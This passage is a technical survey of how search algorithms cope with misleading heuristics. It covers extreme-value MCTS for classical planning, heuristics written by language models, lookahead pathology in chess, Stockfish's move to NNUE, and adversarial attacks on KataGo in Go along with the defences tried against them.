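A planner can keep a misleading heuristic but distribute its search effort differently. Some planners favour states that a novelty measure rates as new. In *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning*, Asai and Wissow (2026) instead use the spread of heuristic values under each branch. Their program, GUCT-Uniform, does no rollouts, because random actions would rarely reach a goal. It treats the heuristic values of the leaves below a branch as samples of how good the branch is.

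UCT's averaging works badly with heuristic distance estimates. Its formula assumes that scores lie in a known range, but distance estimates have no upper limit. If four leaves have estimates of 3, 5, 4 and infinity, their average is infinite, so a single dead end makes the whole branch look unsolvable even if it contains a solution. The planner also needs only one good path, so the lowest estimate in a branch can matter more than the typical one.

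Asai and Wissow therefore turn to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, which engineers use to decide how high a river embankment should be. One of its theorems gives the approximate distribution of values beyond an extreme threshold, almost regardless of where the values came from. Values on the wrong side of the threshold don't count, which gives a reason for dropping infinite estimates. The general distribution is difficult to fit, so they use a special case, the uniform distribution, for which the lowest value $l_i$ and the highest value $u_i$ under branch $i$ are enough. The planner follows the branch with the lowest

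$$\frac{u_i + l_i}{2} - (u_i - l_i)\sqrt{6\,t_i \ln T}$$

where $t_i$ is the number of leaves under the branch and $T$ the number under its parent.

Suppose one branch has four leaves with estimates between 4 and 6, a second has two leaves with the same range, and a third has four leaves with estimates of 3. The scores are about −9.9, −5.5 and 3. The third branch comes last despite its lower estimates, because identical estimates indicate a plateau. Unlike the exploration term in UCT, this one grows as a branch gains leaves, so the planner keeps working on the first branch instead of dividing its effort between the first two. Asai and Wissow intend this to help the planner find the exit of one plateau quickly. Its theoretical backing is weak, since the worst case of their regret bound grows with the cube of the number of trials, while the regret of any method grows at most linearly.

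With the FF heuristic and a limit of 10,000 node evaluations per task, GUCT-Uniform solved an average of 606.4 of 772 tasks from 24 domains over five runs, a reported 67.8 more than greedy best-first search. The version with UCT's original formula solved only 412, far fewer than greedy best-first search, so tree search alone did not bring the improvement. The gain was larger with a cruder heuristic that just counts unmet goals, with which GUCT-Uniform solved 492.2 tasks and greedy best-first search solved 354.

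The comparison was closer when they limited time instead of evaluations. With five minutes per task on the 2018 planning competition tasks, GUCT-Uniform solved 80.0 and greedy best-first search solved 67.0. But an earlier version based on a normal distribution solved 81.6, and Softmin-Type(h), which deliberately expands a mixture of good- and bad-looking states, solved 79.6. Results also varied by domain. GUCT-Uniform solved 19 tasks in Snake, where greedy best-first search solved 5, but only 5 in Termes, where greedy best-first search solved 12.

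### Learned heuristics and heuristics written by language models

The alternative is to replace the heuristic. Corrêa and colleagues asked language models to write one as Python code for each of eight domains. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain. They then tested the candidate that solved the most training tasks on much larger tasks. In Blocksworld, for instance, the training tasks had up to 29 blocks and the test tasks up to 488.

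Heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solved 373 of the 720 test tasks. Heuristics trained on each domain by statistical learning solved 371. The FF heuristic solved 243 in the same slow Python planner that ran R1's code, and 295 in a fast C++ planner. FF has to work in every domain, while R1's programs and the trained heuristics each cover just one, so these results don't show that language models write better heuristics than people do.

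In Spanner, R1's heuristic reserves a separate spanner for every nut and adds a large number to the estimate if a nut has none, so it accounts for the deletion that FF ignores. It solved 70 of the 90 tasks, and the trained heuristic solved 73. In Floortile, where robots paint tiles they can't cross afterwards, the order was reversed. FF solved 10 tasks in the Python planner, R1's heuristic 4 and the trained heuristic 2. In Sokoban, R1's heuristic solved 30, while the best of the older handwritten heuristics, running in C++, solved 43. The newer heuristics removed a serious fault in one domain but did worse in others, so they seem to have shifted the problem more than solved it. Counts of solved tasks can't settle this, though, because a heuristic can also solve more tasks by being quick to compute.

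In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite C++ heuristics meant for any domain, and kept the versions that solved more training tasks and solved them faster. On eight unseen domains, the best evolved heuristic solved more tasks than the strongest handwritten heuristic they tested. Runs that started from a heuristic that gives no guidance produced better heuristics than runs that started from FF. But a fast heuristic with many local minima can do well under this selection rule. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) reports that in hierarchical planning, where the planner uses given methods to break large tasks into smaller ones, heuristics written by language models only matched an FF-based planner in the number of tasks solved.

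Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, target local minima by asking for a "direct" heuristic. Suppose a planner starts at the initial state and moves only to successors with strictly lower heuristic values. The heuristic is direct if every state the planner can reach this way is a goal or has a successor with a still lower value. The planner can then reach a goal without search by moving to any lower-valued successor at each step.

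A program checks each candidate heuristic by following all the improving paths in the training tasks, for up to 30 seconds per task. If it reaches a state with no improving successor, it stops and gives the language model that state, its successors and all their values, and the model writes a new version. If it finds no such state within the time limit, it counts the heuristic as direct. In ten domains this took 3.4 candidates per run on average, compared with 25 in the earlier method, and checking took about 11 minutes per domain instead of 206 hours of processor time. Sokoban was among the hardest domains, with nine candidates on average. As far as Pereira and colleagues could establish, the final heuristics were direct on almost all of the larger test tasks.

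This method removes local minima only from the improving paths that begin at the initial state. The heuristic can have any number of them elsewhere, in states that a planner never reaches if it always moves to a successor with a lower heuristic value. If something forced the planner off those paths, the guarantee would no longer apply. A stricter property, which requires an improving successor at every reachable, solvable state, would cover that case, but Pereira and colleagues chose the weaker one because it is easier to satisfy. Even the weaker property is difficult to satisfy in general, since finding a direct heuristic for a single task is as hard as solving the task.

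*LeanPlan* (2026) pairs heuristics from language models with proofs that they never overestimate the distance to the goal. Such a proof lets suitable search methods find shortest plans, but the heuristic can still have local minima. For example, $h^+$ never overestimates the distance, yet it has many local minima.

### Giving the heuristic its own branch

When it is unclear where a heuristic fails, the search can test it at each state. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (Nguyen, Lee and Leong, 2012) does this for a heuristic policy, a rule that names an action in every state. Its method, UCT-Aux, adds one extra option, or "arm", to each node in the tree. When UCT selects this arm, the planner follows the heuristic policy to the end of the simulation and records the result, without growing the tree below that arm. If the policy works well from that state, the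 arm's average result is high and UCT selects it more often. If not, UCT favors the ordinary actions. UCT-Aux keeps UCT's convergence guarantee.

In Obstructed Sailing, one of the test domains, a boat crosses a 30-by-30 grid in changing wind, and each tile has a 40% chance of containing an obstacle. The heuristic steers as directly towards the goal as it can, which is nearly optimal in open water but can leave the boat going back and forth behind an obstacle. On 100 random maps, UCT-Aux did best. The two usual ways to use a heuristic, giving new nodes heuristic starting values and using the heuristic policy for all rollouts, both did worse than UCT with no heuristic. Heuristic starting values did less lasting damage than heuristic rollouts because later simulations outweighed them.

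In the other domain, Sheep Savior, a shepherd and a dog must drive a sheep into its pen and protect it from two ghosts. The heuristic solves a separate problem for each ghost and for the sheep, then averages the resulting action values, so it overlooks the chance that a ghost will kill the sheep. UCT-Aux again did best, particularly with few simulations. This time, using the heuristic in rollouts beat plain UCT, but using it to set starting values didn't.

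Both heuristics are close to optimal in some states and about as bad as random play in others. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heuristics like these come from solving a relaxed problem, such as sailing without obstacles. FF's relaxed plans are also solutions to a relaxed problem.

UCT-Aux fails when its heuristic is mediocre everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues tried a sailing policy that takes the best action 20% of the time and a random one otherwise. This policy nearly always beats random rollouts, so the extra arm looks better than ordinary actions the planner has barely explored, and UCT keeps choosing it. After 200,000 simulations, UCT-Aux had built a tree of 5,970 nodes, compared with 107,107 for plain UCT. The search can abandon the heuristic, but as on the D-chain, it may take far too long to do so.

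*Action Selection for MDPs* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) reserves a fixed share of the search effort for branches that look bad. With probability one half, its Anytime AO* algorithm expands a leaf outside the best solution found so far. If the horizon is finite and there is enough time, it explores everything, so it eventually finds the best plan even if its estimates are wrong. Bonet and Geffner tested it on ten route-finding problems with 20 junctions, where some roads may turn out to be blocked. Starting from a policy that assumes every unknown road is open, Anytime AO* had average travel costs that added up to 1,553, compared with 1,706 for UCT and 1,886 for the policy alone. Anytime AO* used 1,000 iterations per decision and UCT 10,000, though each iteration of Anytime AO* takes longer.

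## Hand-written evaluation functions in chess

A classical planner chooses every action, so it needs only one good path, but in chess an opponent chooses every second move, and a single strong reply can turn a promising move into a loss. The damage from a wrong heuristic value therefore also depends on how the search combines the values of the opponent's replies.

### What an evaluation counts and misses

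A hand-written evaluation function scores a chess position by adding up features that experts consider important. Material usually counts most, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Smaller terms cover features such as king safety, pawn structure and the number of squares the pieces can reach. Programmers tune the weights by having versions of the program play each other.

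The score describes the position on the board, so it can miss a threat that has not done any damage yet. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) gives an example in which Black is in check. If Black moves the king into the corner, White advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. The pawn captures nothing, so the material count stays the same, but Black eventually has to give up a queen and a rook for White's queen. Black's correct move is to advance a pawn, which removes the threat.

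Chess programs traditionally find such threats by minimax search. The program enumerates the possible sequences of moves to a fixed depth, measured in plies (one ply is one move by one player), and evaluates the final positions. It then carries the values back up, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Most programs add alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the result. In the example, a two-ply search with the evaluation from GNU Chess, a free chess program, picks the king move, while an eight-ply search picks the pawn move.

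Deeper search doesn't help if the evaluation makes the same mistake at every depth. A king and two knights are six points ahead of a lone king in material, but they generally can't force checkmate. The same problem occurs in a fortress, a formation that the weaker side can hold indefinitely because the stronger side can't break through. The material count stays the same wherever the stronger side moves its pieces, so the program may keep scoring the position as winning until the game is drawn. Programmers can write a special rule for two knights, but they can't list every fortress in advance.

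### UCT with the GNU Chess evaluation

Ramanujan and colleagues replaced UCT's random playouts with the GNU Chess evaluation, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 simulations per move, the modified UCT scored 96.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000, counting a draw as half a win. But even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search with the same evaluation.

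UCT beat minimax at chess when both programs relied on random playouts, scoring 74% against a two-ply search and 96% against a six-ply one with roughly equal numbers of nodes. Random playouts give very noisy estimates, and UCT removes some of the noise by averaging many of them, while taking maxima and minima tends to pick out lucky results. A good evaluation is less noisy, so averaging helps less, and it matters more that minimax never overlooks a reply within its depth.

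### Shallow traps

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010) attributes much of UCT's trouble in chess to shallow traps. A move leads into a level-$k$ trap if the opponent can then force a win within $k$ plies. A minimax search of depth $k+1$ always detects the trap.

Ramanujan and colleagues searched for shallow traps in 200 grandmaster games and found one in about 12% of the positions reached after 47 plies. This figure includes positions where no good player would be tempted by the losing move. In Go, by contrast, it is very unlikely that one move would end the game abruptly while an alternative would let it last for dozens more moves. Chess also has many "soft traps", which cost a player material or position but do not immediately lose the game. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, the researchers found at least one position where two-ply and eight-ply searches disagreed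 significantly about the value of the best move.

The table shows UCT's estimates in four chess positions, one for each trap level. UCT processed about as many nodes as minimax needs to find the trap. The correct value of every trap move is −1, a certain loss.

| Level of the trap | Value of UCT's preferred move | Value of the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
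| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

Averaging can hide a refutation. Suppose White makes a move to which Black has 30 replies. One reply gives checkmate at once, which is worth −1 to White, and the other 29 leave White slightly better, at 0.1. Minimax takes the lowest value, −1. After one visit to each reply, UCT's average is about 0.06. This error doesn't last, because UCT then picks the mating reply repeatedly and the average falls.

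A longer forced win is harder to find. In a level-3 trap, Black's winning reply doesn't end the game yet, so its first visit returns an ordinary value and UCT doesn't favour it. White may then have 30 defences, and Black needs a mating answer to each. As long as some defences return ordinary values, UCT chooses those for White, and the average value of Black's reply stays ordinary. With 30 moves per position, there are 27,000 sequences of three plies but 24.3 million of five.

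Ramanujan and colleagues also started UCT in the trap positions, so that every simulation passed through them. UCT quickly identified the level-3 trap. At level 5, its estimate was still above −0.15 after searching ten times as many nodes as minimax needed. At level 7, it found the trap in only some runs. The simulations often went deeper than necessary, and with the level-5 trap, nearly 70% of the effort went to nodes more than five plies down.

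After UCT finds a winning line, the earlier simulations still keep the average value of its first move low. If a move has averaged 0 over 10,000 visits and every later visit returns 1, the average takes another 23,333 visits to reach 0.7. Ramanujan and colleagues measured this delay in artificial two-player games with a choice of two moves each turn. One first move won if the player later made one more correct move, but most of the endings below it averaged 0. The other lost against correct play, although its endings averaged 0.5. When the player's second correct move came early and the opponent's refutation lay deep, UCT settled on the winning move after about 560 simulations if its first samples favoured that move, and after 3,800 if they favoured the losing one.

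### Changing the backup or the leaf values

One possible remedy is to keep UCT's way of choosing branches but back up maxima and minima instead of averages. Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, tried this in the board game Mancala, evaluating positions by the difference between the numbers of stones the players had captured. The averaging and minimax versions were about equally strong with 500 simulations, and the minimax version won by a growing margin with more. It also beat ordinary minimax search with alpha-beta pruning.

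Whether minimax or average backups work better depends on how noisy the leaf values are. Painter and colleagues found that averages worked better in Go, and Ramanujan and Selman found the same in Mancala when the leaf values came from random playouts and a node had few visits.

Better leaf values can also expose a trap. In a typical grandmaster position, Ramanujan and colleagues ranked the moves by letting two players, each searching two plies ahead, play the game out. The ranking was close to that of an eight-ply search, much closer than rankings from the GNU Chess evaluation or random playouts. In the example with the trapped rook, the two-ply playouts found the correct pawn move, which a single two-ply search missed. However, these playouts require much more computation than an evaluation because every move needs its own search.

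### Why deeper minimax search usually helps

Minimax avoids traps within its search depth, but searching deeper can make its decisions worse. In the early 1980s, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered games with this property, called lookahead pathology. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) use a small calculation in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* to show how it can arise.

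Suppose an evaluation function labels each position a win or a loss for the player to move at the root, and each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The player has two moves. A one-ply search labels both resulting positions and labels the root a win if either position is labeled a win.

| True results of the two moves | Chance that the search mislabels the root | If $e = 0.1$ |
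|---|---|---|
| Both win | $e^2$ | 1% |
| One wins, one loses | $e(1-e)$ | 9% |
| Both lose | $1-(1-e)^2$ | 19% |

Labelling the root directly would be wrong 10% of the time. Search reduces this error unless both moves lose, in which case a single false win is enough to make the result wrong. With 30 losing moves instead of two, the chance of an error rises to 96%. A high branching factor (many moves per position) therefore makes pathology more likely.

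Errors in real chess evaluations are not independent. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, and Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko regard this property, called local similarity, as a major feature of practical games. An evaluation that overrates all the positions at the edge of the search by about the same amount still ranks them correctly. Sadikov and colleagues found that searching deeper in the king and rook against king endgame could make the values less accurate but the decisions better.

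The number of different scores an evaluation can give, called its granularity, also matters. An evaluation that only distinguishes wins from losses often gives several moves the same score. In simulations by Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010, *When is it better not to look ahead?*), pathology was most likely when positions had many moves, local similarity was low and there were few possible scores.

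Other explanations are simpler. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) shows that pathology disappears if errors are less likely in the positions that a deeper search reaches. Judea Pearl suggested in 1983 that traps, which cause trouble for UCT, help prevent pathology in minimax because a line that ends within the search has an exactly known result.

Pathology occurs in real games, but rarely. Zuckerman and colleagues report that in the two chess endgames Nau and colleagues studied, deeper search was better overall but worse in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. In a modified form of Kalah, a version of Mancala, a one-ply search made better decisions than a five-ply search. Ramanujan and Selman reproduced that result, but the pathology disappeared when they made the simulated evaluation more accurate deeper in the tree.

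Zuckerman and colleagues propose a minimax search that also passes an estimated error up the tree and stops early where searching deeper would increase that error. In a highly pathological setting of Kalah, it beat ordinary minimax at every depth. The method depends on a reasonable estimate of how often the evaluation is wrong.

### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that lookahead pathology also affects UCT, using artificial games they call critical win-loss games. Every position is a win for one of the players. If the player to move is losing, every move leads to another lost position. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate, which is the same for both players. At $\gamma = 0$ no mistake is possible, and at $\gamma = 1$ a winning player has only one correct move.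 These games contain very many winning endings for both sides, unlike the D-chain, where the best result is hidden among many worse ones.

To find realistic values of $\gamma$, researchers used Stockfish 13, a strong open-source chess program, to measure critical rates, the share of alternatives to the best move that give a win away. They collected about 20,000 positions in each of four settings, 10 or 36 plies into games played with either random or good moves. A 20-ply search determined which side was winning, and 19-ply searches identified the moves that gave the win away. The critical rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of positions. At 36 plies, most positions had a rate either above 0.9 or below 0.1.

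These figures probably overstate how unforgiving chess is. Nguyen and Ramanujan ignored draws and counted any score above zero as a win. So in a level position, a move that shifts the score from slightly above zero to slightly below it counts as losing a won game.

They also took the leaf values from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, with no search and the neural network switched off. They evaluated about 100,000 chess positions this way for each method of choosing moves. The scores of winning and losing positions overlapped, especially in well-played games. For each position in the artificial games, they then drew a random score from either the winning or the losing distribution.

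For each combination of settings, they ran UCT on 500 games with a maximum depth of 50 plies. They divided the share of correct first moves at each budget by the share at 10 simulations, so a ratio below 1 meant more search made the choices worse. The pathology at $\gamma = 1$ persisted in games 2,000 plies deep. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it occurred mainly with many moves per position and a large exploration constant, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it hardly occurred at all.

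These results may apply only weakly to chess. Minimax also made worse decisions with deeper search in these games, particularly when $\gamma$ was 0.7 or more, yet in real chess deeper minimax search almost always improves play. The artificial games must therefore lack some property of chess that prevents this effect. It may be local similarity between positions, since Nguyen and Ramanujan drew each position's score separately. It may also be early endings, since they made the games so deep that the search rarely reached the end of a game. They leave open whether UCT is pathological in any real game, and advise users to check by plotting performance against the search budget.

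### Pathology with a perfect evaluation

Their proof that UCT can be pathological even with perfect leaf values (Theorem 1) covers games with $\gamma = 1$. With a budget of $N$ simulations, it applies if the exploration constant satisfies

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

The proof first shows that such a constant makes UCT search evenly. Suppose a position has $n$ visits and two of its moves have $n_1$ and $n_2$, with $n_1 < n_2$. UCT prefers the less visited move if

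$$c\sqrt{\ln n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right) > Q_2 - Q_1$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the moves' average scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is at most 1. With the constant above, the left-hand side always exceeds it, and UCT fills the tree level by level regardless of the scores.

The second step shows how quickly the averages of good and bad moves converge in such a tree. With $b$ moves per position, the shares of winning positions below a correct first move and a wrong one differ by $k^j$ after $j$ further plies, where

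$$k = 1 - \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

With 30 moves per position and $\gamma = 1$, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points after two plies. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 1.7 points, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it is 27 points. A very short search can do better because most of its values come from just below the root, where the difference is largest.

The theorem requires values of $c$ far larger than anyone would use: at least 8,500 for 1,000 simulations, and about 6.6 million for 100,000. Ramanujan and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best in their chess experiments. The theorem therefore shows that averaging alone can cause pathology, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

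In the experiments, pathology often appeared at much smaller constants than the theorem requires. With Stockfish-derived scores and $\gamma = 1$, it appeared at all five constants that Nguyen and Ramanujan tried. With perfect leaf values, it appeared when the constant was high. Errors in the scores therefore seem to contribute at lower constants, probably by making it harder for UCT to concentrate on the better moves.

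### Stockfish's change of evaluation

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, so its developers could replace the evaluation and keep the search. On August 6, 2020, they added a neural network called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), first developed for shogi. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the program recalculates only parts of the network after a typical move, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor. The developers trained the network on the values that moderate-depth searches returned for millions of positions, so it could learn to recognise some threats that a count of features would miss until a search played them out.

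The network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543 of 60,000 fast games against the version with the hand-written evaluation. It scored 63%, a gain of 93 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. With twice the time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points. Both versions had the same time, so these figures already account for the network's slower evaluation.

The hand-written evaluation was faster, so the developers kept it alongside the network for a while. A change from the same day, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), restricted the network to positions with fairly balanced material, because the hand-written evaluation was good enough for lopsided ones. Stockfish 12, released that September, was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, and *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* attributes the gain mainly to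 the network.

Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation, about a quarter of the program's code, in July 2023. In a note reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they described it as "probably the best of its class" but no longer important to the program's strength. They had also hoped it would suggest useful inputs for the network, but it had not. According to the project's wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the old evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, which corresponds to a score of roughly 19% against it.

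Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without a hand-written evaluation function. It gained up to 27 Elo points over the previous release, though other changes contributed. It also added a second, smaller network for quickly evaluating positions in which one side is clearly ahead.

Some old faults remained after the switch to a learned evaluation. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, was the first version to use "threat inputs", which encode more directly which pieces are under attack. Its developers also refined correction history, which adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search. They reported that these and other refinements made the program significantly better at detecting stalemates and judging fortresses, so earlier versions with a network still had trouble with both.

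Stockfish's neural networks introduced new faults. In September 2026, the developers of Stockfish 19 removed the small second network, which had performed poorly in some positions. They also rescored hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish's evaluation can therefore inherit that network's errors. In Go, opponents have learned to exploit such errors.

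## Learned value networks in Go

Go positions are hard to evaluate with hand-written rules. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. A group can be doomed for dozens of moves before anyone captures it, so counting stones is a poor way to tell who is ahead. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful hand-made heuristics for Go, and programs had to learn instead, at first from game records and later by playing themselves.

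### Learning a value from self-play

The first AlphaGo learned partly from the moves of human experts. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero no human games and no knowledge beyond the rules. For each position, its neural network outputs the prior probabilities $p$ of the moves and a value $v$ between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Training repeats three steps.

1. The program plays games against itself and chooses every move by MCTS.
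2. For each position, it records the share of simulations that went to each move, $\pi$, and the final result for the player to move, $z$, which is 1 or −1.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the error

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \ln p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the result of the game, and the second pulls the priors towards the choices of the search. Since the search usually chooses better moves than the priors alone, copying it improves the network, and the better network improves the next search. Nobody has to decide what a strong shape is worth.

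The outcome $z$ comes from a game between two copies of the same program, so $v$ estimates the chance of winning when both sides play as that program does. This can differ from the true value $V^*$. If both copies overlook the same threat to a group, the group survives, its owner wins, and training on that result reinforces the mistake.

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learns in the same way, but its developers designed more of it by hand. *Learning to Play* stresses how general AlphaZero's method is, whereas *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how KataGo also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. The result of a game is a noisy yes-or-no signal, and these more detailed targets noticeably speed up learning. KataGo also has some hand-designed inputs, such as a map of stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long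 forced chase. Its developers choose the scoring rules, the exploration constant, the number of simulations per move and the opponent, which in self-play is always KataGo itself.

A learned evaluation is slow to compute. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero evaluated 16,000 positions a second in Go and 80,000 in chess, where Stockfish evaluated 70 million. Because it searches so few positions, AlphaZero depends heavily on each value being right.

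### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In an ordinary AlphaZero-style search, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the attacker used KataGo's network instead. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not need access to its weights.

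The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more simulations.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The attacker had left a few stones in KataGo's territory. Human players would treat those stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo got no points for the area until it had captured them. KataGo had trained under the same rules, so this was a mistake by the network rather than a change in the objective. A hand-written rule against early passing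 stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. This attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could usually save the ring by defending in time, but its network rates the ring as safe. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

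The table shows how often it beat KataGo without the passing rule. The attacker used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations is about 2,400 times as much search and takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, yet it reduced the attacker's win rate by only 25 percentage points. The last two rows are based on few games, and the 95% confidence interval for the bottom one runs from about 58% to 84%. The overall drop from 97.3% is not due to chance, though the drop between one million and ten million simulations could be.

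### Why more search corrects so little

Averaging reduces errors that vary from leaf to leaf. Suppose each leaf estimate is the true value plus a shared error $b$ and an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ leaves is then off by $b$, plus noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Increasing $n$ from 4,096 to ten million makes the noise 49 times smaller but does not change $b$.

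KataGo's value network makes largely the same error on a ring position and on the positions that follow it. Looking a few moves further therefore only leads to more positions with the same wrong value, as with a fortress in chess. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

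Suppose the network gives KataGo a 0.99 chance of winning throughout a branch where its true chance is 0, except in positions after the capture, which it judges correctly. If a share $f$ of the leaves lies beyond the capture, the average is

$$Q = 0.99\,(1 - f)$$

This formula does not include the number of leaves. If no leaf lies beyond the capture, the average is 0.99 whether there are a hundred leaves or a million. If a tenth of the leaves lie beyond it, the average is still 0.89.

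To raise $f$, the search has to reach the capture, but the network that misjudges the ring also guides the search. Attacking a group it considers safe would waste moves, so the network probably gives the attacking moves low priors. Suppose each has a prior of 0.05, and KataGo's replies each have a prior of 1. While the value estimates are similar, PUCT divides simulations roughly in proportion to the priors, so a line with $m$ attacking moves gets about one simulation in $20^m$. A search with 4,096 simulations would then reach a capture two attacking moves away, a million would reach four, and ten million would reach five. The 0.05 is only an illustration, but for any prior below 1, the number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the distance to the capture.

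Once simulations reach the capture, PUCT sends more of them there because the line is good for the attacker. The average value then falls, but by that point KataGo may be unable to save the ring. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged decisive positions more accurately with a larger search budget, but this helps only if the search finds the capture while there is still time to defend.

The passing attack fits this explanation because its damage comes within a move or two. The attack won almost every game when KataGo did not search, but only 15% when KataGo ran eight simulations per move. Its win rate recovered to 88% when the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly instead of assuming that KataGo did none.

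The reason the network misjudges rings is less certain. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggests that it counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This would work for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and be counted again. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The network's internal activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training against the attack changed the same channels, which supports a connection between them and rings but does not establish Wu's explanation.

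### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% at 100,000.

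In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant parts of the board, and trained it through self-play.

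They then trained new attackers against each defended network. The results are below, along with a 27% figure from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work.

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate, by simulations per move for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 |
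| Ring positions, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the final attacker | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. More search weakened this attack more than it weakened the ring attacks. Wu attributes this to the blind spot being only two or three moves deep.

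All three defences either worked against the attacks they were trained on or made new attacks take more computing power, but all three could still be beaten. The nine-round network beat every earlier attacker, but the final attacker, trained with 26% as much computing power as the network, still won 42% of games at a very large search budget. The new attackers mostly found other kinds of ring, with a different size or a different group inside. What the network learned about one kind did not carry over to another, though the differences hardly matter to a human player.

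The 4% in the table shows that search can compensate when a network is only partly wrong. The nine-round network had probably learned to judge some positions in these lines correctly, so a larger search could find them. But the final attacker's 42% shows that the network still had errors that search rarely corrected.

The vision transformer's 78% is harder to compare with the other results because the transformer was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 simulations to reach the level of top humans. Still, it misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, which counts against the idea that convolution alone causes the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore situations that neither copy can exploit. They suggest training with a varied population of opponents or generating many more kinds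 of attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

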